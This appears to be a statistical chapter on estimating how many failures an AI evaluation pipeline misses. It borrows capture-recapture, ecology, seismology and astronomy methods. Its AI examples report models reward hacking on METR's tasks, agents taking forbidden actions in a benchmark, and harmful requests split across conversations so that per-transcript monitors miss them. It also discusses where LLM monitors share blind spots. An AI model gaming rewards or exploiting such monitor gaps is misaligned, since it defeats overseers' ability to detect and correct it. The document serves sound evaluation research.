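### Failures with no agreed definition

All these corrections assume that each transcript has a true label, but for some failures, careful reviewers disagree about what should count. Before the main evaluation, Caldwell and colleagues compared their AI judge with five people who had each read the same 100 runs. All five people agreed on only 68 of them. The next table, calculated from their figures, shows how the number of violations and the judge's apparent error rates change with the rule for combining the five opinions.

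| A run is a violation if flagged by | Violations in 100 runs | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 57 | 100% | 60% |
| At least three | 74 | 100% | 35% |
| At least one | 89 | 92% | 9% |

The judge flagged the same 83 runs in every row, but its false positive rate varies from 9% to 60% because most of its supposed false alarms were runs that some of the human reviewers had also flagged. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the number of failures under whichever definition the calibration labels used, so the estimate of missed failures is meaningless if an evaluator calibrates with one rule and reviews the pool with another.

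The wording of the rubric can matter as much. *ScopeBench* counts any forbidden action as a violation, even if the target system blocks it. By that definition, the script and the judge together found 558 violations. If it counted only runs in which the agent obtained the secret code, there would be 273.

Some disagreement is ordinary error that discussion can settle, as it did in the *TensorBound* audit. Lee and colleagues assume that discussion always settles disagreement. If reviewers still disagree after comparing reasons and clarifying the rubric, a forced majority vote hides real ambiguity. The evaluator can instead replace the yes-or-no label with the share of reviewers who call the transcript a failure. The estimators from the earlier sections still work with these fractions, and they estimate the number of failures a typical reviewer would report. A bootstrap over reviewers can show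 how much that estimate depends on which reviewers took part.

Reporting by grade is better when clear and borderline cases differ in seriousness or in how easily the pipeline finds them. Astronomers do this with candidate gravitational lenses. Suppose reviewers in the running example also marked 120 transcripts in the pool and three in the audit as borderline.

| Grade | Found in pool | Found in audit of 600 | Estimated missed | Estimated recall |
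|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 2 | 330 | 48% |
| Borderline | 120 | 3 | 495 | 20% |
| Both | 420 | 5 | 825 | 34% |

A classifier is likely to give borderline failures lower scores, so recall will often be worse for them. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may care mainly about the first row, while someone revising the rubric needs the second. Each grade has so few audit finds that both estimates need the exact intervals described earlier. Reviewers must also fix the boundary between the grades before they see where each transcript came from.

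## Estimates from the overlap between detectors

An evaluator who runs two detectors on the same log can estimate the number of missed failures without a random sample. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish have marks, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds about 500. In a log, the failures each detector finds are one catch, and the failures both detectors find correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

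Suppose the evaluator in the running example also runs a keyword search, designed without looking at the classifier's results. The search flags 800 transcripts, and 200 of them are already in the pool. Reviewers read the other 600 and confirm 80 new failures.

| | Search found it | Search missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier found it | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Classifier missed it | 80 | unknown | unknown |

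The classifier found 120 of the search's 200 failures, so its recall is probably about 60%. Its own 300 finds would then be 60% of about 500 failures. If the detectors found n₁ and n₂ failures and shared m of them, the general formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

estimated failures = n₁ × n₂ / m

The empty cell of the table follows from the other three. With a for the failures both detectors found, and b and c for those only one of them found,

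missed by both = b × c / a

This gives 180 × 80 / 120 = 120 failures that neither detector found.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the detectors share few finds, and it does not exist when they share none. *Completing Linnaeus's inventory of the Swedish insect fauna*, which estimates the number of insect species in Sweden from the share of trapped species that were new, uses Chapman's correction:

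estimated failures = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's correction hardly matters in the running example, where it gives 499, but it matters more with weaker detectors. *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2015) reports a simulation of a population of 1,000 with independent detection rates of 30% and 10%. The Lincoln–Petersen estimates averaged 1,021 and Chapman's averaged 999.

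The usual standard error for the running example is about 22, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 455 to 540 failures. This estimate required reviewers to read 600 extra transcripts, and they found 80 new failures in them. The random audit also took 600 transcripts, but it could only place the number of missed failures between 40 and 1,190. The overlap method looks like a much better use of reviewers' time, provided that it meets assumptions a random audit does not need.

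### What the formula assumes

- The population is closed, meaning that both detectors search the same fixed set of transcripts.
- The evaluator matches finds correctly. If the detectors flag different cheats in one transcript and the evaluator counts that as a shared find, the estimate is too low.
- The detectors are independent, so the classifier is as likely to find a failure that the search found as one that the search missed.
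- All failures are equally easy to catch. It is enough for this to be true of one detector, provided the detectors don't influence each other.

The first two conditions are easy to satisfy in a stored log with numbered transcripts. The last two are much harder to satisfy unless one of the detectors is a random sample, which catches every failure with the same probability whatever the other detector does. Lewis and colleagues use a random test set in this way to decide when to stop a legal review.

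Reviewers' errors also affect the estimate. If reviewers recognise only 88% of the failures they read, all three counts shrink by about 12%, and so does the estimate.

### METR's comparison of two detectors

Small numbers can make the method almost useless, as a case from June 2025 shows. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, searched its tests for cheating. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, staff inspected runs with abnormally high scores. This does not work on HCAST, another set of tasks, because scores there cannot exceed 1, so METR used a language model to monitor the transcripts, and people reviewed the runs it flagged.

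METR then compared the monitor with the high-score heuristic on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both found two of the same reward hacks, only the monitor found another two, and only the heuristic found one more. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 reward hacks in total, which implies one that neither method found. Chapman's version gives 5.7.

The table shows how much the estimate would have changed if one method had treated one run differently.

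| | Both | Monitor only | Heuristic only | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Heuristic finds one more of the monitor's | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Heuristic misses one of the shared finds | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Monitor misses one of the shared finds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the two methods were independent, an exact interval for the total number of reward hacks runs from 5 to 37, calculated from the hypergeometric formula as for audits. Between 0 and 32 were therefore missed by both methods. METR did not calculate an estimate, but concluded that its counts may be significantly too low, which is about as much as five cases can support.

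The comparison is also weak evidence about the monitor's recall. The monitor caught two of the three cases the heuristic found, which is compatible with a recall anywhere from 9% to 99%. METR reported that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs, a figure that relied on the monitor. Correcting for a recall of two-thirds would raise it to about 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 7%, even before allowing for the change of model and tasks.

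Some reward hacks were also harder to catch than others. The heuristic detects only cheating that raises the score, so it misses the many attempts that fail. When METR read every run in three task families where high scores had exposed cheating, it found far more examples than the heuristic had. If the monitor also detected successful cheating more easily than failed attempts, an estimate of six is too low.

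### Detectors that find the same cases, or different ones

Suppose some failures in the running example are obvious, in that the model's plan appears explicitly in its output, and others are subtle. Also suppose the detectors are independent within each kind, but both detect a larger share of the obvious failures.

| | Classifier | Search | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 140 | 112 | 250 |
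| Subtle | 100 | 60 | 8 | 750 |
| All failures together | 300 | 200 | 120 | 500 |

The separate estimates add up to 1,000 failures, twice the estimate from the combined counts. The combined estimate is too low because most of the failures that both detectors found are obvious ones. This overlap makes each detector's recall look high, even though each missed most of the subtle failures.

The standard error does not measure this bias. Böhning and van der Heijden simulated two detectors that each found half of a population of 1,000 and had 400 finds in common, whereas independent detectors would have had 250. The estimates were consistently too low, averaging 625 with a standard deviation of only 17.

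The natural remedy is to estimate each kind of failure separately. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, assumes that detectors are independent among cases with the same recorded features, rather than across all cases. This helps only if the evaluator has recorded the feature that matters, and it divides the data into small groups. In the table, the estimate of 750 depends on eight shared finds and has a standard error of nearly 200.

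Detectors that specialise in different kinds of failure make the estimate too high instead. Suppose a log has 300 answer lookups and 300 cases of tampering with tests. One detector finds 80% of the lookups and 20% of the tampering, and the other finds 20% of the lookups and 80% of the tampering. Each finds 300 failures, but both detectors find only 96 of the same ones, so the formula gives 938 failures when the log has 600.

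Both errors also occur in public health. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, point out that death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cases, while clinics serving separate areas may have few patients in common. They suggest setting limits on the dependence and reporting the resulting range. For two detectors, the dependence can be written as an odds ratio θ, which is 1 under independence and above 1 when the detectors favour the same cases:

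missed by both = θ × b × c / a

In the running example, the estimate is 120 if θ is 1, 240 if θ is 2 and 600 if θ is 5. The mixture of obvious and subtle failures has a θ of about 5.2, so an evaluator who considered only values up to 2 would still have got estimates that were far too low.

### A minimum number of missed failures

An evaluator may not know how strongly two detectors depend on each other but still be confident about the direction of the dependence. If θ is at least 1, both detectors missed at least b × c / a failures. Chang and Zhang prove a version of this bound for any number of AI agents whose finds people have checked.

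Their theorem divides some or all of the agents into two groups and applies only to the relevant items that every agent outside those groups missed. It assumes positive dependence, meaning that among these items, one found by either group is no less likely to be found by the other. The number of relevant items missed by every agent is then at least b × c / a for those two groups. If the assumption holds for several ways of choosing the groups, the largest of these minimums applies. A minimum for the number missed also gives a maximum for recall.

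Chang and Zhang apply this to their example of 1,000 papers, where human experts accepted 120 of the 200 that three AI reviewers nominated. Each reviewer nominated 30 accepted papers that neither of the others did, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone nominated 30, reviewer 2 alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. Comparing reviewer 1 with reviewers 2 and 3 combined gives a minimum of 83, and the theorem uses the larger minimum, 150.

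From the verdicts alone, recall could have been anywhere from 13% to 100%, so the new upper limit is a large improvement. An audit can also test the assumption of positive dependence behind that limit. If 150 or more acceptable papers remain among the 800 outside the pool, a random audit of 192 of those 800 should find at least 36 acceptable papers on average. Finding only ten would be strong evidence against the assumption.

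To use the theorem, an evaluator must send everything each detector flags to review and record which detector flagged it. A pipeline that averages its judges' scores, as CAISI's did, can discard transcripts that only one judge flagged, which are the main evidence that failures are being missed.

Chao's lower bound, published in 1987, uses the same evidence. Suppose T searches have found f₁ failures exactly once and f₂ exactly twice. Then

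missed by all ≥ (T − 1)/T × f₁² / (2f₂)

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) sets out the proof, in which each case i has its own probability πᵢ of being found in any one search. The expected number of cases never found in T searches is the sum of (1 − πᵢ)^T. Similar sums give the expected numbers found once and twice. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, connects the three. Its two sides are equal if every case is equally easy to find. Otherwise, the formula tends to give too low a number, because the hardest cases rarely appear even once.

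In the example with papers, f₁ is 90 and f₂ is 18, so the bound is again 150. More searches bring the bound closer to the true total. Böhning and van der Heijden simulated 200 cases, half with a 30% chance of detection per search and half with a 5% chance. The estimated total was 54 too low after five searches and 34 too low after ten. Chao's formula assumes that every search is equally likely to find a given case, so it suits repeated runs of one AI judge better than a strong classifier paired with a weak keyword search.

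### Three detectors and an assumption that data cannot test

With three or more detectors, evaluators can estimate some of the dependence between them instead of assuming they are independent. The standard tool is a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of the expected count in each cell is the sum of a constant and terms for each detector, each pair of detectors, and each larger group, up to all of them together. Three detectors give seven observed counts, but the full model has eight terms, so evaluators usually set the three-way term to zero.

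This assumes that the odds ratio between reviewers 1 and 2 is the same whether or not reviewer 3 nominated the paper. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 nominated, reviewers 1 and 2 both nominated 12, each nominated 6 that the other did not, and neither nominated the other 30. Their odds ratio is therefore 12 × 30 / (6 × 6) = 10. Applying it to the papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate raises the earlier figure from 150 to 1,500.

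| Assumption about the three reviewers | Acceptable papers missed |
|---|---|
| All independent | 68 |
| Positive dependence | 150 or more |
| No three-way interaction | 1,500 |

The data can rule out independence, which predicts that all three reviewers would nominate about four of the accepted papers, whereas they nominated 12. The model with no three-way interaction fits all seven counts perfectly, but its estimate of the missed papers is too high, because only 800 papers remain outside the pool. The same error would go undetected in a log with 99,000 unread transcripts.

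*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) distinguishes a model's description of the cases that were found from its identifying assumption, which connects those cases to the ones nobody found. Data can test only the description, so models that fit the data equally well can give very different totals.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues' main example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, where four lists together recorded 4,400 deaths. The American Bar Association (ABA) list had 1,528 names and the Human Rights Watch list had 685, with 108 in common. If those two lists are independent, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 9,691 deaths. Using all four lists and setting their highest-order interaction term to zero gives 16,941. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the two organisations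 interviewed refugees in similar places and did not try to include or exclude each other's witnesses. But the estimate rises to 12,942 if the odds of being on the ABA list were 30% lower for victims missing from the Human Rights Watch list than for those on it.

They advise researchers not to publish an estimate unless they can justify an identifying assumption from what they know about the lists. This rule is demanding but sensible for AI evaluations. An evaluator can often explain why two detectors should favour the same cases, which supports a minimum estimate, but an exact value for the dependence is much harder to defend.

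### Correlated errors of language models

Evidence suggests that language models used as detectors will usually be positively dependent. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

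Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. In the simulation, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared error does not explain the whole difference. But the result shows that 20 searches may find little more than one search does.

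Hossain and colleagues had models judge which of two responses was better, and found that using models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same company. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

Correlations of this size would badly distort an overlap estimate. Suppose a log contains 1,000 failures and two judges each find 70% of them.

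| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Estimate from overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.07 | 105 | 76 |
| 0.42 | 178 | 26 |

With two leading models, the estimate would be about a seventh of the true number. The correlation for missed failures in long transcripts could differ from the one for choosing between responses, but models do seem to have trouble with the same kinds of transcript. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking on data from several sources. The four strongest models with complete results were all 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long, tool-using transcripts, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. However, the sources differed in many other ways, and the models may have missed different transcripts.

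GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the five models, had a different pattern of errors. It was right on only 58% of examples involving tampering with the reward code, while the other four scored at least 98%. But it did better than all of them on a small group of examples involving interference with the test environment. It also flagged 35% of harmless responses, so using it as the main detector would create a lot of review work. Its finds may still be more useful for an overlap estimate than those of another strong model that misses the same cases. METR's pairing of a language model with a rule about scores follows similar logic.

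### Failures that no detector can see

If the log in the running example contained another 1,000 failures that neither the classifier nor the keyword search could detect, the counts would still be 120, 180 and 80, and the estimate would still be 500. Chang and Zhang's minimum would also stay the same, though it would still be correct as a minimum. If two detectors found exactly the same failures, the estimated number of missed failures would be zero, even if both had missed most failures.

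*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions by people and language models, which together included 316 papers confirmed as eligible. Of these, 175 appeared in at least eight sets and only seven appeared in a single set. This overlap doesn't show that few eligible papers were missed, because the researchers could confirm eligibility only for papers that at least one of four original workflows had let through. A paper that all four rejected could not be among the 316. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many eligible papers every workflow missed.

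Detectors that read each transcript separately can miss failures that are visible only across several. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks for a file-encryption script in one conversation and a page demanding payment in another. Each request could be innocent, but together they make ransomware. The paper's tool groups related transcripts and has an AI agent investigate them together. On Cybench, it found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking as earlier audits.

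Any number of detectors could agree that both conversations were harmless if they read one transcript at a time. A random audit could also miss the ransomware, because its reviewers would read each conversation separately and the sample probably wouldn't include both.

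## Why rare-event catalogues over-represent large and obvious events

Overlap estimates go wrong when some failures are easier to catch than others. Seismologists and astronomers face the same problem because large earthquakes and bright galaxies are easier to detect than small or faint ones. They work out how the chance of detection depends on size or brightness, then correct for it.

### How detection distorts a distribution

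A failure's *detection probability* is the chance that the whole pipeline finds it. The *selection function*, D(s), gives that probability for each value of a feature s, such as size or obviousness. If f(s) is the true share of cases with size s, their share of the catalogue is

g(s) = f(s) × D(s) / R

Here R is the average of D over all real cases, which is the pipeline's expected recall. Dividing by R makes the shares add up to 1.

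Suppose a log contains 100 severe failures, of which the pipeline finds 90%, and 900 mild ones, of which it finds 20%.

| | True number | Detection probability | Found | Share of all failures | Share of finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10% | 33% |
| Mild | 900 | 20% | 180 | 90% | 67% |
| All | 1,000 | 27% | 270 | 100% | 100% |

A third of the failures found are severe, compared with a tenth of all failures. Someone who studied only the 270 that were found would overestimate how serious failures are on average.

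The shares depend only on how D varies with size. If the pipeline found 5% of both kinds, it would miss 950 failures, but about a tenth of its finds would still be severe. In general, the average size in the catalogue exceeds the true average by

Cov(s, D) / R

which is the covariance of size and detection probability, divided by recall. This excess is zero if every case has the same size or the same chance of detection. The formula works for any feature, so a pipeline that favours severe failures also over-represents whatever tends to accompany severity.

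### Weighting each find by 1/D

An evaluator who knows D can recover the true numbers by counting each find as 1/D failures. The 90 severe finds become 90/0.9 = 100, and the 180 mild ones become 180/0.2 = 900. This is inverse probability weighting again. In an audit the evaluator sets the selection probabilities, but here they have to estimate D, for instance by planting known failures, and any error in the estimate carries over into the result.

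The next table varies the detection probability of the mild failures. Their true number is 900 in every row.

| Detection probability | Expected finds | Weight of one find | Standard error | Average estimate if D is set one percentage point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 5 | 60 | 857 |
| 5% | 45 | 20 | 131 | 750 |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 298 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 948 | 82 |

In the last row, the pipeline would find no mild failures 41% of the time, which would make the estimate zero. Finding one would give an estimate of 1,000, and finding two would give 2,000.

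### Earthquakes below the magnitude of completeness

Seismologists can estimate how many small earthquakes they missed because earthquake sizes follow a regular pattern. Li, Wang and Sornette (2025), in *Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness*, give the pattern in its usual form, which Gutenberg and Richter proposed in 1944:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is the slope, which is often close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times as numerous for each one-unit drop in magnitude. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more should have about 10,000 of magnitude 1 or more. If its catalogue lists only 4,000 of those, about 6,000 are missing.

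This calculation has to start from the *magnitude of completeness*, the threshold above which seismologists assume they have detected every earthquake. They often estimate it from the catalogue itself by finding where the counts stop following the law. The maximum-curvature method takes the magnitude with the most recorded events, because smaller events should be even more numerous, and usually adds a margin of 0.2. A stricter method uses the Lilliefors test to check whether the magnitudes above a cutoff fit the exponential distribution that the law implies. In *Evaluating the incompleteness magnitude using an unbiased estimate of the b value*, Godano, Petrillo and Lippiello (2023) look for the cutoff at which the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 1, because the two are equal in an exponential distribution.

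All three methods assume the law in order to find the threshold, and seismologists then need the threshold to estimate the law's slope. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) describes this as a coupled problem. The standard formula for the slope shows why the threshold matters:

b = 1 / (ln 10 × (average magnitude − cutoff))

If the cutoff is too low, the sample is missing some small earthquakes, so the average magnitude is too high and the estimated slope is too low.

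Prabowo and Petrillo (2026), in *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?*, measured this effect in 500 simulated aftershock sequences with a true slope of 1. The vibrations from a large earthquake hide smaller earthquakes that follow it, so the simulation removed about half of all events. The estimated slope was 12.4% too low with a cutoff of magnitude 1.0, and still 9.5% too low with a cutoff of 2.0.

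A 12.4% error in the slope has a large effect on the estimated count because the slope is part of an exponent. Extending the law two magnitudes downwards multiplies the count by 100 if the slope is 1, but by only 56 if it is 0.876. An analyst who used the lower slope would leave out more than two fifths of the small earthquakes. Setting the cutoff too high wastes data, because with a slope of 1, each extra magnitude discards 90% of the remaining events.

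Prabowo and Petrillo also tested two ways of using an incomplete catalogue. The first pairs an earthquake with a later, larger one. If the network detected the smaller earthquake, it would very probably have detected the larger too, so missing events have little effect on the differences in magnitude within pairs. These differences follow the same exponential law as the magnitudes, and the best version of the method underestimated the slope by only 0.3% on average. However, the method doesn't estimate how many earthquakes are missing.

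The second method, replenishment, looks for a region of time and magnitude with suspiciously few events and fills it with simulated ones. It reduced the average error in the slope to 1–2%, but in the sequence the paper shows in detail, it added only 4,422 events when 9,197 were missing. A nearly correct slope is therefore poor evidence that a corrected catalogue contains the right number of events.

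### A twelvefold increase in small earthquakes

A series of damaging earthquakes began in central Italy in August 2016, and researchers produced several catalogues from the recordings. *A comprehensive suite of earthquake catalogues* (Chiaraluce, Michele and colleagues, 2022) compares six of them. The table shows three that each cover about a year.

| Catalogue | Events | Events above magnitude 4 | Completeness, maximum curvature | Completeness, Lilliefors test |
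|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, checked by analysts | 73,009 | 68 | 1.6 | 1.68 |
| Conventional automatic detection | 440,727 | 70 | 0.4 | 2.52 |
| Machine learning | 900,058 | 64 | 0.2 | 2.56 |

Machine learning increased the number of events about twelvefold but found no more large ones, as one would expect if the earlier methods had missed mainly small earthquakes. Detection also depends on factors other than size. The conventional automatic method missed 30 earthquakes above magnitude 3.5, which the researchers added by hand from the analysts' bulletin. Automatic methods can miss even sizeable earthquakes while the ground is still shaking from a much larger one.

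The selection function for this sequence also varies from place to place. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) estimates it without using the Gutenberg–Richter law. For each seismic station, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the chance of registering an earthquake depends on its magnitude and distance. They used these curves to calculate the chance that at least eight stations would register it, and defined the local magnitude of completeness as the smallest magnitude for which that chance reached 99.999%.

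For P waves, the first to arrive from an earthquake, the median detection threshold across the region was magnitude 1.6 in a routine catalogue and 0.5 with machine learning. The machine-learning threshold ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 depending on the location, so a single value for the whole region would be wrong in most places. Detection also faded more gradually with machine learning as magnitude fell. At one station, the chance of detecting a P wave rose from 1% to 99% over 0.87 magnitudes with routine methods and over 1.84 with machine learning.

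These detection probabilities are probably too high for the smallest earthquakes. The method counts a miss only when a station fails to detect an earthquake that is in the catalogue, so earthquakes missed by the whole network are not counted. False detections that coincide with a real event also raise the estimates, as noted in the paper. The combined probability assumes that stations detect or miss an earthquake of a given magnitude and location independently of each other, which is similar to the assumption behind overlap estimates.

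### When the law does not continue downwards

The law can be used to estimate the number of missed earthquakes only if it holds below the threshold. It may not, since the two completeness estimates for the machine-learning catalogue are magnitudes 0.2 and 2.56. If the law is reliable only above 2.56, estimating the count down to magnitude 0.2 requires extending the law by 2.36 magnitudes. This multiplies the count by 229 if the slope is 1 and by 133 if it is 0.9.

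In *Inconsistencies and Lurking Pitfalls in the Magnitude–Frequency Distribution of High-Resolution Earthquake Catalogs*, Herrmann and Marzocchi (2020) tested several detailed catalogues from California and Italy and found that most departed from the Gutenberg–Richter law at low magnitudes. For the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, the maximum-curvature method estimated that the regional network's catalogue was complete above magnitude 1.1, but the magnitudes fitted the law only above about 3.5. The main reason was that the catalogue measured small and large earthquakes on different scales, which did not line up near magnitude 3.5. The estimated slope was below 1 for magnitude cutoffs under 3.1, rose to about 1.2 at higher cutoffs, and then settled near 1.05.

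Herrmann and Marzocchi attribute such departures from the law mostly to mixed magnitude scales, uneven completeness and faulty processing. The true sizes may therefore still follow the law, but this is little help to an analyst who has only the recorded magnitudes.

The Lilliefors test can also make a catalogue look less complete than it is. Stallone and Spassiani (2025), in *Correcting exponentiality test for binned earthquake magnitudes*, simulated catalogues that were complete above magnitude 1.0 and recorded magnitudes to one decimal place. The estimated threshold was 1.04 for 10,000 events, 1.70 for 100,000 and 2.65 for a million. The error arises because analysts add random noise to turn rounded magnitudes back into continuous ones, and that noise has slightly the wrong distribution. This error probably doesn't explain the Ridgecrest result or the figure of 2.56 for Italy, because those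 catalogues record magnitudes to two decimal places, and Herrmann and Marzocchi found that the noise made no significant difference at that precision for up to a million events. Very large catalogues can still fail the test because of departures from an exponential distribution that are too small to matter in practice.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic about the law. They attribute departures from it at low magnitudes mainly to missing records, because recent catalogues with better detection follow the law down to smaller magnitudes. They also prefer a gradual selection function to a sharp threshold. Ogata and Katsura's 1993 model multiplies the law by an S-shaped detection curve, as in the formula for g(s) above. One parameter sets the magnitude at which the network detects half of the earthquakes that occur, and another sets how quickly detection improves around that magnitude. Li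 and colleagues object that this curve is symmetrical, whereas real detection often drops steeply for small earthquakes and approaches certainty more slowly for large ones. Their asymmetrical model performed best of the four they compared.

A good fit does not prove that the law and the selection function are both right. If the true slope is 1 but the chance of detection falls by 21% with each one-magnitude step down, the recorded earthquakes will follow the law perfectly with a slope of 0.9. The catalogue will appear complete at all magnitudes, even though it misses a larger share of earthquakes at each step down. Only outside evidence, such as the station records in Italy, could reveal the error. Evaluators are in a weaker position than seismologists because no comparable law is known for the severity of AI failures.

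### Malmquist bias and the volume a survey can see

Astronomers call their version of this problem Malmquist bias, after Gunnar Malmquist, who analysed it in the 1920s. A survey that records every star above some apparent brightness includes luminous stars at greater distances than dim ones. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a star 100 times as luminous as another is visible ten times as far away, in a volume 1,000 times as large. If the two kinds are equally common in space, the survey will contain about 1,000 luminous stars for every dim one.

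The usual correction weights each object by 1/V_max, where V_max is the volume within which the survey could have detected it. Maarten Schmidt introduced this method for quasars in 1968. It is equivalent to weighting by 1/D, where D is V_max divided by the total volume studied. Astronomers can calculate V_max from an object's luminosity and the survey's brightness limit, so they don't have to infer D from the detected objects. But the simple version assumes that objects are spread evenly through space. A chance cluster of dim galaxies near the Earth would distort the result, because each would have a very large weight.

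A third approach builds the selection function into a statistical model. The astronomer chooses a formula for the true distribution, f(s; θ), with unknown parameters θ, and looks for the values that make the observed sizes most likely:

likelihood = product over all finds of f(sᵢ; θ) × D(sᵢ) / R(θ)

R(θ) is the recall the survey would have if θ were correct. Leaving it out would mean treating the finds as a random sample of all objects.

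In the example with severe and mild failures, the only unknown in f is the share of failures that are severe, q. The chance that a find is severe is then

0.9q / (0.9q + 0.2(1 − q))

A third of the finds are severe, and this expression equals one third when q is 0.1. Expected recall is then 27%, so the 270 finds imply 1,000 failures in total.

This matches the answer from weighting by 1/D because the example has only two classes and the model doesn't constrain their shares. The answers differ when there are many sizes and the model is a smooth curve. The curve then determines the estimate at sizes with few finds, so no single find can add 1,000 cases to the total. But the astronomer must assume that the curve has the right shape at sizes where the survey finds almost nothing. Extending the Gutenberg–Richter law has the same weakness.

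### What gravitational lens searches select

A massive galaxy can bend the light of a galaxy behind it into an arc or several separate images. Astronomers call this strong gravitational lensing. The Einstein radius measures how far the images lie from the centre of the lens, and it grows with the lens's mass. A lens with a small Einstein radius is hard to recognise because its own light obscures the images.

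*Strong lensing selection effects* (Sonnenfeld, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the selection function into two factors: the chance that a pair of galaxies produces images that a telescope can separate, and the chance that the search identifies the pair as a lens. Simulations can supply the first factor, but the second is harder to obtain because searches usually combine several automatic cuts with human inspection.

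One study simulated about 300,000 massive galaxies, of which 2,113 produced detectable lensing, and then varied the smallest Einstein radius that a search would accept. It measured how much heavier a galaxy's stars are than their light suggests. With no cutoff, the typical value was 7% higher for lenses than for galaxies in general. The difference rose to 10% with a cutoff of 0.5 arcseconds and to 23% with a cutoff of 2 arcseconds. The bias grows because heavier galaxies have larger Einstein radii, so selecting for large radii also selects for heavier galaxies. It was also larger in simulations where galaxies of similar brightness varied more in mass, as the covariance formula would suggest.

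In this simulation, the search found every lens above the cutoff and none below it. Herle, O'Riordan and Vegetti (2023), in *Selection functions of strong lens finding neural networks*, made an early measurement of which lenses real classifiers are more likely to find. They trained networks on simulated images, half of which contained lenses, and compared the lenses that passed a given cutoff with all the lenses in the test set. They expressed the cutoff as a significance level in σ, where a higher value requires a more confident classification.

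The table shows the medians for a network tested on galaxies with realistic, complicated shapes. The "source" is the distant galaxy, and the Sérsic index describes how concentrated its light is.

| Median | All lenses | Above 8σ | Above 12σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein radius (arcseconds) | 0.839 | 0.879 | 1.04 |
| Source radius (arcseconds) | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.194 |
| Source Sérsic index | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.62 |

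Among lenses that passed the strictest cutoff, the typical Einstein radius was 24% too large and the typical source was 11% too large, with more concentrated light. The network still classified 99.6% of its test images correctly, so high accuracy at an ordinary cutoff is a poor guide to which lenses will pass a strict one. Large surveys need strict cutoffs to keep the number of candidates manageable for human reviewers.

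How steeply a lens's mass falls off from its centre did not affect whether the networks found it, so the lenses they find should be representative in that respect. Herle and colleagues warn that the biases could grow over time, because astronomers use the lenses that one network finds to train the next. The cutoffs at which the biases appear depend on the simulated training images, so they would need to be measured separately for another network.

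The people who check a network's candidates also have preferences. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1) The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2025) mixed simulated lenses with a wide range of sizes and clarity into the candidates to measure which ones their experts would recognise.

### Restricting the claim or correcting the count

When the probability of detection varies with event size, an evaluator can either make claims only about sizes where detection is nearly complete or correct the count at smaller sizes. Suppose the evaluator in the example with severe and mild failures knows each detection probability only to within five percentage points.

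| | Found | Possible detection probability | Implied true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 85–95% | 95–106 |
| Mild | 180 | 15–25% | 720–1,200 |

The same uncertainty about D hardly affects the estimate for severe failures, but it leaves a range of almost 500 for mild ones. This is the main argument for reporting only on severe failures, since an evaluator who does so needs neither a precise value of D nor a law that still holds at small sizes.

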